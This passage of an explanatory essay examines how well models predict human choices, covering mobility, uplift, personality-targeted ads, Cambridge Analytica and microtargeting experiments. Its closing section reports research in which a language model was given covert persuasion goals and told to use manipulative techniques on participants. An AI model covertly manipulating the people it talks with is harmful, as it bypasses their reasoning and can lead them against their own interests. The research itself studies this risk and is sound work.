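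The survey model still made smaller errors than the register model when both predicted the same people. It also got much worse when retrained without the questions about intentions. Registers covering millions of people therefore did not replace the answers to a few questions about plans. But adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both kinds of data, so the registers contained some information the survey had missed.

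Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much births depend on chance by simulating people who all had a fixed intention and acted on it. In the simulation, couples who wanted a child conceived in a random month, and some pregnancies and some contraception failed. The best possible predictions for the survey scored between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births came from failed contraception. The best real model scored 0.76, so better data or methods might help. But the simulation assumed that people never change their minds or separate, so the true maximum is probably lower.

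### Self-rated health and death

Self-reports help to predict death. Ganna and Ingelsson (2015) studied 498,103 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and examined how 655 measurements related to death within five years. According to *The development and validation of an index to predict 10-year mortality risk*, which presents a similar index for older people, Ganna and Ingelsson reduced these to 11 or 13 items, depending on the person's sex. The items include the person's rating of their own health, as well as age, smoking, walking pace and past diagnoses of cancer, heart disease and diabetes.

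The rating was useful even alongside the diagnoses, which suggests that it contains information they lack. People's ratings often differ from other evidence about their health. *Cross-classification between self-rated health and health status* divided 373,761 Biobank participants by whether their health status was favorable or unfavorable. In the unfavorable group, 61% rated their own health as good or excellent, and in the favorable group 16% rated it as fair or poor. Some of these people were presumably wrong, but others may have noticed breathlessness or fatigue before a doctor found the cause. People's reports of what they can do also seem useful. *The Utility of Measures of Physical Behavior, Function, and Fitness* reports that self-reported walking pace was particularly good at distinguishing people who died from those who survived.

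As in the study of suicide attempts, people described themselves and a model made the forecast, so the result does not show that people could have accurately estimated their own chances of dying.

### Predicting the next hour and the next word

The highest estimates of how predictable people are come from much shorter horizons. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, reported "a 93% potential predictability" in the movements of mobile phone users. They used three months of records from 50,000 people, according to Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010). The finding was only about a person's location in the next hour, to within the area served by one phone mast, typically about 3 square kilometers, so that headline goes well beyond it.

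The 93% is also an upper limit, not the accuracy of an actual prediction. Researchers first estimate the entropy of a person's movements, which is how uncertain their next location remains once one knows the sequence of their past locations. They then find the highest possible share of correct guesses, Π, by solving

H = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

where H is the entropy in bits and N is the number of places the person visits. The first two terms on the right are the uncertainty about whether the best guess is correct. The last is the uncertainty about where the person is if it is wrong. Someone with 50 places and an entropy of 0.76 bits has a limit of 93%.

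Most of this predictability comes from people usually staying where they are. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, used location data from the phones of 604 people in a Copenhagen study, most of them students.

| Task | Simple rule | Share correct | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will the person be in the next hour? | Where they are now | 88.3% | 95.5% |
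| Which place will they go to next? | The place they most often go to from here | 39.8% | 71.1% |

A researcher can make anyone look almost perfectly predictable by choosing a short enough time interval. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a similar illusion in forecasts of scientists' careers. A scientist's h-index, which measures how much they have published and how often others cite it, is cumulative, so next year's value is always close to this year's.

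These forecasts are also limited because people go to new places. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, which tracked more than 400 people, found that first visits and places visited only once are among the main obstacles to accuracy. A model that chooses from a person's past locations cannot predict their first visit to a restaurant, even if they have already booked a table. The studies did not collect people's own predictions of where they would go next, which would probably be very accurate for most people.

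Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, applied the same method to writing. They estimated how often an ideal algorithm could guess the next word in a Twitter user's posts. Their data covered 927 users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most.

| Earlier posts available | Upper limit on guessing the next word |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 53% |
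| Unrelated users' | 51% |
| The user's contacts' | 61% |
| The user's contacts' and the user's own | 64% |

All the figures except the first are extrapolations to a very large number of accounts. From the last two rows, Bagrow and colleagues concluded that a platform could reach 95% of the possible accuracy without any of the user's own posts, and that deleting an account therefore gives less privacy than people might expect.

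But strangers' posts alone reach 80% of the possible accuracy, because anyone's next word depends heavily on English grammar, common phrases and the day's news. Contacts supply about 10 of the 13 percentage points that strangers cannot. This large share fits the finding that people's friends know things about them that they do not report themselves. The limit applies to predicting words, however, and gives little evidence about whether friends' posts could predict a decision to resign or get married.

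### Choices that depend on the forecast

The people in these studies did not see the predictions about them. Someone who sees a prediction can act on it, and the British brain researcher Donald MacKay argued that this limits even a perfect forecaster. In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), MacKay supposed that the brain was as predictable as clockwork and asked whether people would then have to accept a prediction of their own choices.

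In this argument, a scientist examines someone's brain and calculates what they will choose on Friday. The person's beliefs are part of their brain's state, so if they read the prediction and believe it, their brain is no longer in the state the scientist used for the calculation. The scientist could instead find a prediction that will come true if the person believes it. But its truth is guaranteed only if they believe it, so they would not be mistaken to reject it. An observer who says nothing to the person can be certain of the choice in advance, but no prediction is certain in the same way for the person choosing.

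Suppose Nora has until Friday to answer a job offer, and on Monday a model predicts that she will decline. If the prediction stays sealed until she answers, it cannot affect her choice, and MacKay's argument does not apply. Companies' churn scores and campaigns' turnout scores are usually hidden from the people they describe too. If Nora reads the prediction on Monday, whether it comes true depends on how she reacts.

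| Nora's reaction | If told "accept" | If told "decline" | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts regardless | Accepts | Accepts | "Accept" |
| Declines regardless | Declines | Declines | "Decline" |
| Goes along with the prediction | Accepts | Declines | Both |
| Does the opposite | Declines | Accepts | Neither |

If Nora is determined to do the opposite of what the model predicts, no prediction disclosed to Nora can be right, however much data the model has. If Nora goes along with predictions, either prediction will come true. The second case best fits MacKay's argument, since a prediction of "decline" would be correct only because Nora believed it.

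The argument is weaker when Nora would decline whether or not Nora believed the prediction, because disbelieving it would then be a mistake. MacKay's reasoning works for a complete description of Nora's brain, which would include whether Nora believes the description, but it does not automatically extend to a single act. Much everyday behavior doesn't depend on whether people believe a prediction about it. For example, most people told that they will brush their teeth tonight will do so anyway.

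A model could avoid being proved wrong by predicting a probability. If Nora's chance of declining changes smoothly with the chance the model discloses, there must be at least one figure that remains correct after Nora sees it. If Nora leans against predictions so that a disclosed chance of p produces an actual chance of 1 − p, that figure is 50%, and Nora learns nothing from it.

This obstacle differs from missing data, a poor model or an event that is still to come. Fink asks in the title of *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* whether the indeterminacy is "Ontic, Epistemic, or Logical". An ontic gap would be in the world itself, because nothing has yet settled the choice, while an epistemic gap would be in what the forecaster knows. MacKay's gap is logical, and would remain even if every cause were fixed and the forecaster knew them all. Rummens and Cuypers (2010), in an abstract on PhilArchive,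 also say that the step from determinism to predictability needs qualification.

### Knowing by deciding

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people usually know what they are doing without observing themselves. She imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says "butter" and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and changing the list would not fix it. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record. A statement of intention is like the shopping list, while a model's prediction is like the detective's record, except that the prediction is made before the action.

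Richard Moran developed a related view in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). When someone asks Nora, "Will you take the job?", Nora normally answers by thinking about the job and the city and deciding. After looking for evidence about what people like Nora tend to do, Nora would still have to decide.

If the envelope stays sealed, the model may give a better answer on Monday than Nora could, because Nora is still undecided. On Friday morning Nora decides to accept, and now knows the answer without any data on past choices. If the model predicted "accept" on Monday, it was right four days earlier than Nora could have been. Anscombe and Moran's view does not imply that the decision was unpredictable.

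Their view also does not imply that people will do what they decide. A decision is good evidence of what a person will do if the act is in their power and they do not change their mind. In the Dutch survey, only 12 of the 337 women with partners who said they did not expect another child had one within three years. People who intended to vote, or to finish a thesis by a certain date, followed through much less reliably.

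If Nora opens the envelope and reads "You will decline, because you have declined three similar offers", the prediction is not in itself a reason to decline. Simply accepting it would be a way of avoiding the decision. But she shouldn't ignore it. If she turned down the earlier offers because of last-minute nerves and regretted it each time, the prediction is a useful warning.

Moran discusses a similar case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A gambler has sincerely resolved to stop but has broken such resolutions before. If he looks only at his resolution, he will overlook strong evidence that he may fail. But looking only at his record would lead him to treat the resolution as just another fact about himself, like his height, instead of something he has to keep up. A model that predicts a 90% chance of relapse could prompt him to close his betting accounts and give a friend control of his money. If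 he then doesn't gamble, the prediction will look wrong, although it may have been an accurate estimate of what he would have done without seeing it.

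## Predicting a choice and changing it: experiments on targeted messages

Suppose a model correctly predicts that the gambler has a 90% chance of relapse, and a charity is deciding whether a counselor should phone him. The call might cut that chance to 50%, make no difference, or raise it by reminding him of betting. To decide, the charity needs to know how much the call would change his chance of relapse, which neither the forecast nor a record of his past bets measures.

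### Uplift

Marketers call this change "uplift":

uplift = chance of acting with the message − chance of acting without it

A forecast of behavior usually estimates only the second of these chances. In an invented example, a phone company can afford to send a discount to one of three subscribers.

| Subscriber | Chance of staying without the offer | Chance of staying with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
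| Has already signed up with a rival | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Thinks the price is too high | 70% | 85% | +15 points |
| Has forgotten about the subscription | 80% | 65% | −15 points |

A perfect churn model would put the first subscriber at the top of its list, but the company would waste the discount because that subscriber would cancel anyway. The discount would be better spent on the second, who would stay if offered it. The company would do better not to contact the third, because the offer would remind them of a bill they no longer need to pay.

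Nobody can observe one person's uplift directly, since the same person can't both receive and not receive an offer at the same time. Companies instead estimate the average uplift by sending the offer to a random group and comparing that group with everyone else. To find out who responds best, they repeat the comparison within groups of similar customers.

Estimating how much a message changes a choice takes far more data than predicting the choice. Suppose 10% of customers leave each year, and an offer cuts that by 1 percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a company needs about 28,000 customers in its experiment. To detect a 1-point difference in the offer's effect between two halves of its customer base, it needs about 113,000. A churn model can learn from every past customer because the records show whether each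 one left, but no record shows what a customer would have done under the other treatment.

### Likely leavers and persuadable customers

Companies usually send retention offers to the customers their models rank as most likely to leave. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) tested that practice with field experiments at two companies. A North American membership organization added a gift to its renewal notice, and a Middle Eastern wireless company texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up their accounts. Each company chose at random who received its offer. Ascarza then used a random forest to estimate how the offer's effect varied with facts the company already held, such as a customer's location and recent activity.

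The experiments covered more than 14,000 customers. Their risk of leaving had little correlation with their response to the offer, and the customers most likely to leave were almost entirely different people from the most responsive ones. At the wireless company, how recently a customer had been active predicted whether they would leave but not whether the offer would work. Their data usage did predict their response.

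In Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2021), Ascarza describes an example based on a membership organization that gave its members a gift. The gift made members who had visited the venue in the past year more likely to renew, but it made those who had not visited for a long time less likely to do so, perhaps by reminding them how little they used the membership. An experiment that reported only the average could find no effect.

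The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award* reports that targeting the most responsive customers instead of the riskiest reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. These figures are estimates from the experiments' data, not results of a further campaign, but they are fairly credible because the experiments assigned the offer at random, so some customers of every kind received it and some did not.

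Contacting customers who are likely to leave can also backfire. In *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher describe a large experiment in which a company encouraged some customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of these customers left, compared with 6% of those who received no recommendation. The advice was presumably good for the customers, but it may have prompted people who had been paying without much thought to compare other companies' prices.

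*In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017) reviews the wider research and concludes that academics have put an "inordinate amount of effort" into predicting churn and too little into deciding whom to contact. The paper also discusses customers who phone to cancel. The call identifies a customer who is leaving with more certainty than any model could, but the company still has to find out whether that person can be won back.

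Businesses also need to consider customer value alongside uplift, since some customers are worth more than others. The method in *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* ranks customers by how much an offer changes both their chance of leaving and what they go on to pay, minus the offer's cost.

### What targeting is worth

The same reasoning applies when a campaign contacts everyone but could send different people different messages, which is microtargeting. Its value is the average effect of each person's best message, minus the average effect of the single best message sent to everyone:

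V = averageᵢ(maxₘ τᵢₘ) − maxₘ(averageᵢ τᵢₘ)

where τᵢₘ is the effect of message m on person i. Suppose a campaign has two messages, and the public consists of two equal groups.

| Message | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 points | 1 point | 2.0 |
| B | 1 point | 2 points | 1.5 |
| Each group's best | 3 points | 2 points | 2.5 |

Sending A to everyone yields 2.0 points and perfect targeting yields 2.5, so targeting is worth at most half a point.

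A real campaign has to guess which group each person is in. If it guesses right with probability p, group 1 moves by 1 + 2p points on average and group 2 by 1 + p, for an overall average of 1 + 1.5p. The correlation of 0.56 between Facebook likes and personality scores implies an accuracy of 69%, which gives an average of about 2.04 points, 0.04 more than sending A to everyone. Below two-thirds accuracy, sending A to everyone works better.

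If the groups are the upper and lower halves of a personality trait, two-thirds accuracy requires a correlation of 0.50. The pooled correlations for likes, posts and phone data ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4.

Because A is the safer message, a careful campaign should send B only to people who have more than a two-thirds chance of being in group 2, and A to everyone else. If the model's scores and the trait both follow a bell curve, this rule never does worse than sending A to everyone.

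| Correlation between model and trait | Correctly sorted | Effect if the campaign sorts everyone | Effect if it sends B only when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 0.30 | 60% | 1.90 | 2.01 |
| 0.56 | 69% | 2.04 | 2.09 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The numbers are invented, and targeting would be more valuable if messages worked better on one group and worse on the other. But the example shows how a model can contain real information about people and still add almost nothing to a campaign.

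Tailoring messages also helps only if the best message differs from person to person. If message A moved the two groups by 3 points and 1 point, and message B moved them by 2 points and half a point, the groups would respond very differently, but A would be better for both. Knowing who was in which group would help the campaign decide whom to contact, but not what to say.

The measured benefit of targeting depends heavily on what it is compared with. In the example, sending everyone the wrong message yields 1 point, so perfect targeting is 150% better than mismatching but only 25% better than the best single message. Experiments often report the comparison with mismatching, but a campaign deciding whether to target needs the comparison with the best single message.

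### Advertisements matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known field test of personality targeting, three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by what people had liked but not by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to find pages whose fans scored unusually high or low on a trait. For example, fans of "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts, and fans of the science fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverts.

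For the first campaign, graphic designers made ten ads for a British beauty retailer, five to appeal to extraverts and five to appeal to introverts. Over seven days, the researchers showed each set to both an extraverted and an introverted audience of women aged 18 to 40. The second campaign advertised a crossword app in the United States, with one ad for people high in openness and one for people low in it. The table gives purchases or installations per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the published counts.

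| Audience | Ad that matched their personality | Ad meant for the opposite personality |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer: introverts | 16 | 8 |
| Beauty retailer: extraverts | 14 | 11 |
| Crossword app: low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app: high openness | 478 | 537 |

Matz and colleagues report that women who saw a matching beauty ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one. Crossword ads were 1.31 times as effective when they matched. Both figures use mismatched ads as the baseline. Targeting has a smaller advantage over showing the introverted beauty ads to both audiences. Assuming audiences of equal size, that would have produced about 13.6 sales per 100,000 women, compared with 15.1 from matching, so targeting gains about 11%, or 1.5 extra sales per 100,000 women.

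Even that 11% is uncertain. It depends entirely on extraverts buying more after seeing the extraverted ads (117 purchases) than after seeing the introverted ones (90). With audiences of about 800,000 each, a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the ads were equally effective.

For the crossword app, the ad meant for people low in openness did better with both audiences, although the difference among people high in openness was small enough to be chance. Showing that ad to everyone would have produced about 4% more installations than matching did. Targeting therefore had no value under the formula, even though the low-openness audience clearly responded much more strongly to the ad meant for them.

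The third campaign was for a game in which players shoot bubbles. The company already advertised to fans of similar games, and the researchers found that this audience was somewhat introverted. They replaced the usual text, which promised intense action, with "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The new ad led 0.37% of the people it reached to install the game, up from 0.32%. The researchers used personality data to tailor the message to the group as a whole, which required no predictions about individuals.

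Matz and colleagues argue that their results are conservative because they inferred each person's personality from a single like instead of a full history. The sorting does seem to have been rough. Fans of the extraverted pages averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean on extraversion, but fans of the introverted pages averaged only 0.20 below it. If scores follow a bell curve, about 71% of the first audience were more extraverted than average, and about 58% of the second were less extraverted than average. Better sorting should increase the gain from matching the beauty ads. It would not have helped the crossword campaign unless people with more extreme openness scores preferred the other ad.

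### Did the ads reach comparable people?

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (2018) that the campaigns were not proper experiments. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook chose which members of each audience saw each ad. Its system shows an ad to the people it predicts will respond, and updates its choice as responses come in. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people, and a difference in sales may reflect who saw the ads rather than the ads' content.

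An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose ad X outsells ad Y among all customers. Among young women, X makes 20 sales per 100,000 and Y makes 18. Among older women, X makes 10 and Y makes 8. If the system shows X mostly to older women (80%) and Y mostly to young women (80%), X will average 12 sales and Y 16, so Y will appear to sell a third more even though it is the worse ad. Braun and Schwartz (2024) analyze this problem in platforms' own testing tools and explain why platforms have little incentive to let advertisers separate the effect of an ad from the effect of the algorithm that delivers it.

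According to the crossword campaign's published counts, the matching ad reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience, while the other ad reached 8,926. It is hard to rule out that the two groups differed in ways that matter, though this uneven delivery doesn't prove that they did.

In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agree that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies but argue that they are unlikely to explain this pattern of results. The original analysis had also found the same effects after controlling for age and, in the crossword campaign, gender. Their argument has some merit. A system that simply found likely buyers for every ad would raise sales for all of them, but in the beauty campaign, each audience bought more after seeing the ads matched to it. To produce that result, the system would have had to find better customers for the matching ads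 in both audiences. This could happen if, for instance, the people in each audience who respond early to an ad's style are also the keenest shoppers. Controlling for age would remove only part of that effect.

Sharp and colleagues also objected that the findings refute psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) disagreed in *Reply to Sharp et al*. The fairest reading of the dispute is probably that the ads' wording and images made some difference to who bought, and that nobody can say how much of the measured difference came from how Facebook delivered the ads.

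Researchers can avoid the delivery problem by randomizing people instead of ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, had 1,810 Facebook users install a browser extension. For some of them, the extension replaced Facebook's targeted ads with untargeted ones, and clicks on ads fell sharply.

So Facebook's targeting works in the sense that an advertising system mostly matches people with products, such as campers with tents. It can do this without finding words that will change a camper's mind. Clicks are also a poor measure of how much an ad changes what people do, because someone who has already decided to buy a tent is especially likely to click on an ad for one.

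### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy in the British group SCL, made personality targeting famous. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success at swaying voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, seized 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and tried to reconstruct what the company had done. ICO (2020) sets out the conclusions in a letter to a parliamentary committee.

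Much of the data came from an app built by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. About 300,000 Facebook users took its personality quiz, and the app also collected data on their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Kogan modeled the personalities of the users and their friends from their likes. From 2014, Kogan's company sold SCL data that eventually covered about 30 million American voters. SCL matched this data with voter files and commercial data by name, date of birth and location, then scored each voter's partisanship, voting frequency and personality. It used the scores to group similar people for political ads.

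SCL's analysts followed an ordinary method, downloading free, widely used software and trying several kinds of model to see which predicted best. The Commissioner found no proprietary technology in this work. The models had some success with the people whose data the analysts had used to build them, but their accuracy for anyone else "was likely much lower". SCL claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the Commissioner thought may have been an exaggeration. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the models and worried about what the company was saying in public.

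The investigators could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign used Facebook-derived data, or which data it used. They did find signs that SCL had used similar models with data from the Republican National Committee. The letter describes predictions of voters' traits and views, but no experiment that measured whether the ads changed anyone's vote. Even if the predictions had been excellent, the company would have needed such experiments to measure the ads' uplift.

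Some accounts say the company also played a role in Britain's vote to leave the European Union. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a 2024 paper, says the company was involved in the Vote Leave campaign. The Commissioner found that Kogan's data could not have been used in the referendum, because the data SCL received was about American voters. Cambridge Analytica did limited work for a different group, Leave.EU, analyzing the UK Independence Party's membership data. Vote Leave did use AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that had built software for SCL, which may explain the confusion.

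### Experiments on political messages

Campaigns and many scholars believe in tailoring messages to their audience. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) quotes a textbook's advice that "the persuader moves the message to the receiver". Skeptics mainly question how much people differ in their responses. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) notes that microtargeting assumes that different groups respond differently to the same message, which some researchers dispute, but adds that most scholars accept that microtargeting can persuade.

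Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested that assumption in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, they ran 59 experiments with 49 ads and about 34,000 people. Some participants watched a campaign ad and others an unrelated one, then all rated the candidates. On average, an ad moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 on a five-point scale, and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The effects varied little with who sponsored the ad, what it said, or who was watching. If an ad affects everyone about equally, the two halves of the targeting formula are nearly equal and a voter's profile is of little use.

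The researchers compared groups they could identify, such as Democrats and Republicans. If some voters are much easier to persuade than others but the difference doesn't follow party, sex or age, these comparisons could easily miss it. A campaign would find the difference just as hard to use unless it had better data.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured the gain from targeting more directly in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They showed many people randomly chosen ads about American policy and used machine learning to find which ads worked best on which kinds of people. They then recruited new people and compared the targeted ads with other strategies, including a single message for everyone.

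The second step is essential for the same reason that researchers test a personality model on new volunteers. Suppose ten messages all move a group of voters by exactly 2 points, but the experiment's estimates are typically off by 1 point. The message that looks best will seem to move the group by about 3.5 points. A campaign that chose a "best" message for each group this way would find a large gain from targeting where none exists, and that apparent gain would vanish when the messages were tested on new participants.

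When all the ads aimed to change the same attitude, the targeted ads were on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives, but this advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues. Using more than one personal characteristic to choose the ad did not increase the advantage. The advantage was smaller in a second study, where the researchers used targeting to choose which issue to raise with each person.

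A 70% gain is important for a campaign, but the effect is still small. If an untargeted ad moved 0.7 voters in 100, as in the 2016 experiments, one that was 70% more effective would move 1.2. If a single characteristic is enough, targeting doesn't require intimate knowledge of the voter. Campaigns have long sent different letters to pensioners and students.

### Messages tailored by a language model

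Writing a separate message for every voter used to be impractical, which limited targeting. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether language models remove that limit. In their experiment with 8,587 participants, a website sent some participants' answers about their demographics and politics to GPT-4, which wrote each of them a message on one of four political issues. Other participants read a message written without any personal information.

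The messages raised support for some positions by up to 12 percentage points. On average, tailored messages raised support by 4.8 points and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Changing the number and kind of personal facts made no clear difference. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two more experiments, in which messages customized by a language model changed people's attitudes but were not much more persuasive than a single generic message.

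Other studies found that tailoring helps. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit particular psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 people, the tailored messages had significantly more influence than non-personalized ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also found that people responded better to political ads that suited their personality, and that a language model could produce such ads automatically.

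The results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Some of the studies that favored targeting asked people how persuasive they found a message, which is easier to shift than their position on an issue. People may well prefer an ad that sounds like them without changing their minds. The studies also made different comparisons. Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored messages with generic ones that were already strong, while a message designed for the opposite personality is easier to beat.

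In all these experiments, participants described themselves in questionnaires, so the language model did not have to guess their traits from their behavior. A real campaign would lack this advantage. If it worked from digital traces, it would sort some people wrongly, and in the two-message example such errors eliminated nearly all the gain. On the other hand, GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might make better use of information about a person. The experiments also gave the models fairly brief profiles rather than years of someone's history.

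Meta-analyses suggest that matching a message to its reader usually helps a little. *Does tailoring matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007) pooled 57 studies of printed health advice tailored to the reader and found an average correlation of 0.074 between tailoring and changes in behavior. If half of all readers changed their behavior, that would correspond to roughly 54% of those with tailored advice and 46% of the rest. That gain of seven or eight people in 100 is worthwhile for a clinic that would be sending the leaflets anyway. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, 2022) covered 702 experimental tests and also found that messages matched to people's motives were more persuasive on average.

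Knowing about targeting may not be enough to resist it. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) tested a pop-up that appeared when a political ad matched someone's personality closely enough to suggest targeting. The matched ads kept their persuasive advantage despite the warning. In an earlier study that the paper describes, people who first received information about their own personality became better at spotting ads aimed at them. Accurate self-knowledge may therefore help people recognize a targeted message, though that study did not test whether it made the ads less persuasive.

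### Learning who responds from many experiments

Nearly all of these studies tried to predict people's responses from their traits, habits or demographics. A company that contacts the same people repeatedly can instead learn from their past responses. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026), in *Learning from Many Experiments*, used data from a telecommunications company in the Middle East that texted promotional offers to its prepaid customers. The company ran 140 campaigns over 96 weeks, many of them more than once. Each week, it selected the customers who qualified for a campaign and randomly chose which of them to text.

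Over two years, a customer might therefore qualify for 20 offers and receive 10 of them. Suppose they topped up their account in six of the ten weeks with an offer and three of the ten without. The apparent uplift is 30 percentage points, but the typical error with so few weeks is about 21 points, so one customer's history is close to useless on its own. Ebbes and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which starts each customer's estimate near the average and adjusts it as evidence about that customer builds up. It can also separate the customer's effect from those of the campaign and the week.

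About two thirds of the variation in the offers' effects came from differences between customers that the company's other data did not reveal. Comparisons between Democrats and Republicans, or between extraverts and introverts, would miss such differences. In held-out data, a targeting rule based on the model raised revenue on average, with far fewer people contacted. The average gain was modest, but it exceeded 10% for some campaigns. About 80% of the gain came from customers' hidden responsiveness rather than from characteristics the company could observe.

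This is strong evidence that people differ in how easily a message moves them, and that a company can learn these differences by experimenting on them. The evidence comes from one company's text messages about phone credit, where a customer's response is immediate and easy to record. A political campaign rarely sees how one voter responds to dozens of messages and never sees how that person voted, whereas an app that people open every day can run such experiments constantly.

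People may also be poor judges of uplift in their own behavior. A customer can remember topping up after a text, but not what they would have done without it. Participants in Koehler and colleagues' budgeting study, for example, greatly underestimated how much the service would help them save. Nobody asked the phone company's customers how much the offers affected them, so we don't know whether the model's estimates would have been more accurate than theirs. If so, this would be a clear but narrow case of a model estimating something about people's behavior better than they could themselves.

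The company's advantage also shrank as it sent more offers, because customers became less responsive. Their responsiveness recovered only slowly after the offers stopped.

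## From prediction to individual manipulation by AI: the argument and its premises

A phone company that texts offers to its customers for two years can learn something about what moves each of them. Some people expect AI systems to learn this about everyone, from far richer information, and to use it to change what people believe and do. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will hold intimate data on individuals.
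2. They will predict people better than people predict themselves.
3. Such predictions reveal what would move each person.
4. Those individual levers are much stronger than the ones that work on people in general.

If all four premises hold, whoever controls such a system could tailor its approach to each person and sway them far more effectively than a campaign with one good message. But even a perfect model of a person adds little if a strong general argument moves them almost as far as one built for them.

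Harari made a version of this forecast at Davos, moving directly from a system that understands people to one that can manipulate their feelings and decisions. Salvi and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 as a debater in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, call the ease and low cost of personalizing AI's arguments "particularly menacing". Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that persuasive AI could help people run "coercive personalized influence campaigns". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the few kinds of misuse that could cause severe harm.

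### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and lets them weigh these. Manipulation gets around their reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this view, an attempt to manipulate someone wrongs them even if it fails. It also harms them if it succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for them.

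Persuasion can use personal knowledge without being manipulative, as when a doctor who knows that a patient runs marathons explains honestly how smoking will slow them down. Someone who emails a million people about the same imaginary lottery prize is manipulating them without any personal knowledge. The forecast is about manipulation that uses personal knowledge, as when a chatbot that has learned that a user panics about money late at night offers a loan at that hour.

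Most experiments measure how far people's opinions move, which doesn't show whether manipulation moved them. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to study manipulation and its effects separately. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, some participants discussed public policy, money or health with the model Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers gave the model a covert goal and, in one condition, told it to use specific manipulative techniques. The model used them and changed some people's beliefs and behavior, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict its success. A system may not need these techniques to persuade people, so counting them is a poor way to tell which systems are influential.

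### What AI systems know about their users

The claim about intimate data is the best supported of the four. Chatbots can now remember earlier conversations, and users can connect them to other apps. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model received summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a summary of a long questionnaire about the person for another, and no personal information for a third.

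Participants in all three groups disclosed more about themselves as the days went on. The number of disclosures rose fastest in the group whose model remembered, although that group did not report opening up more than the other groups did. The difference in disclosures was small, and the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. If it holds up, people may not notice how much more they tell a system that remembers them.

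These data can also move between systems. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) asked people who already used a chatbot to have it write a "handoff document" from which the researchers' own chatbot could learn their preferences.

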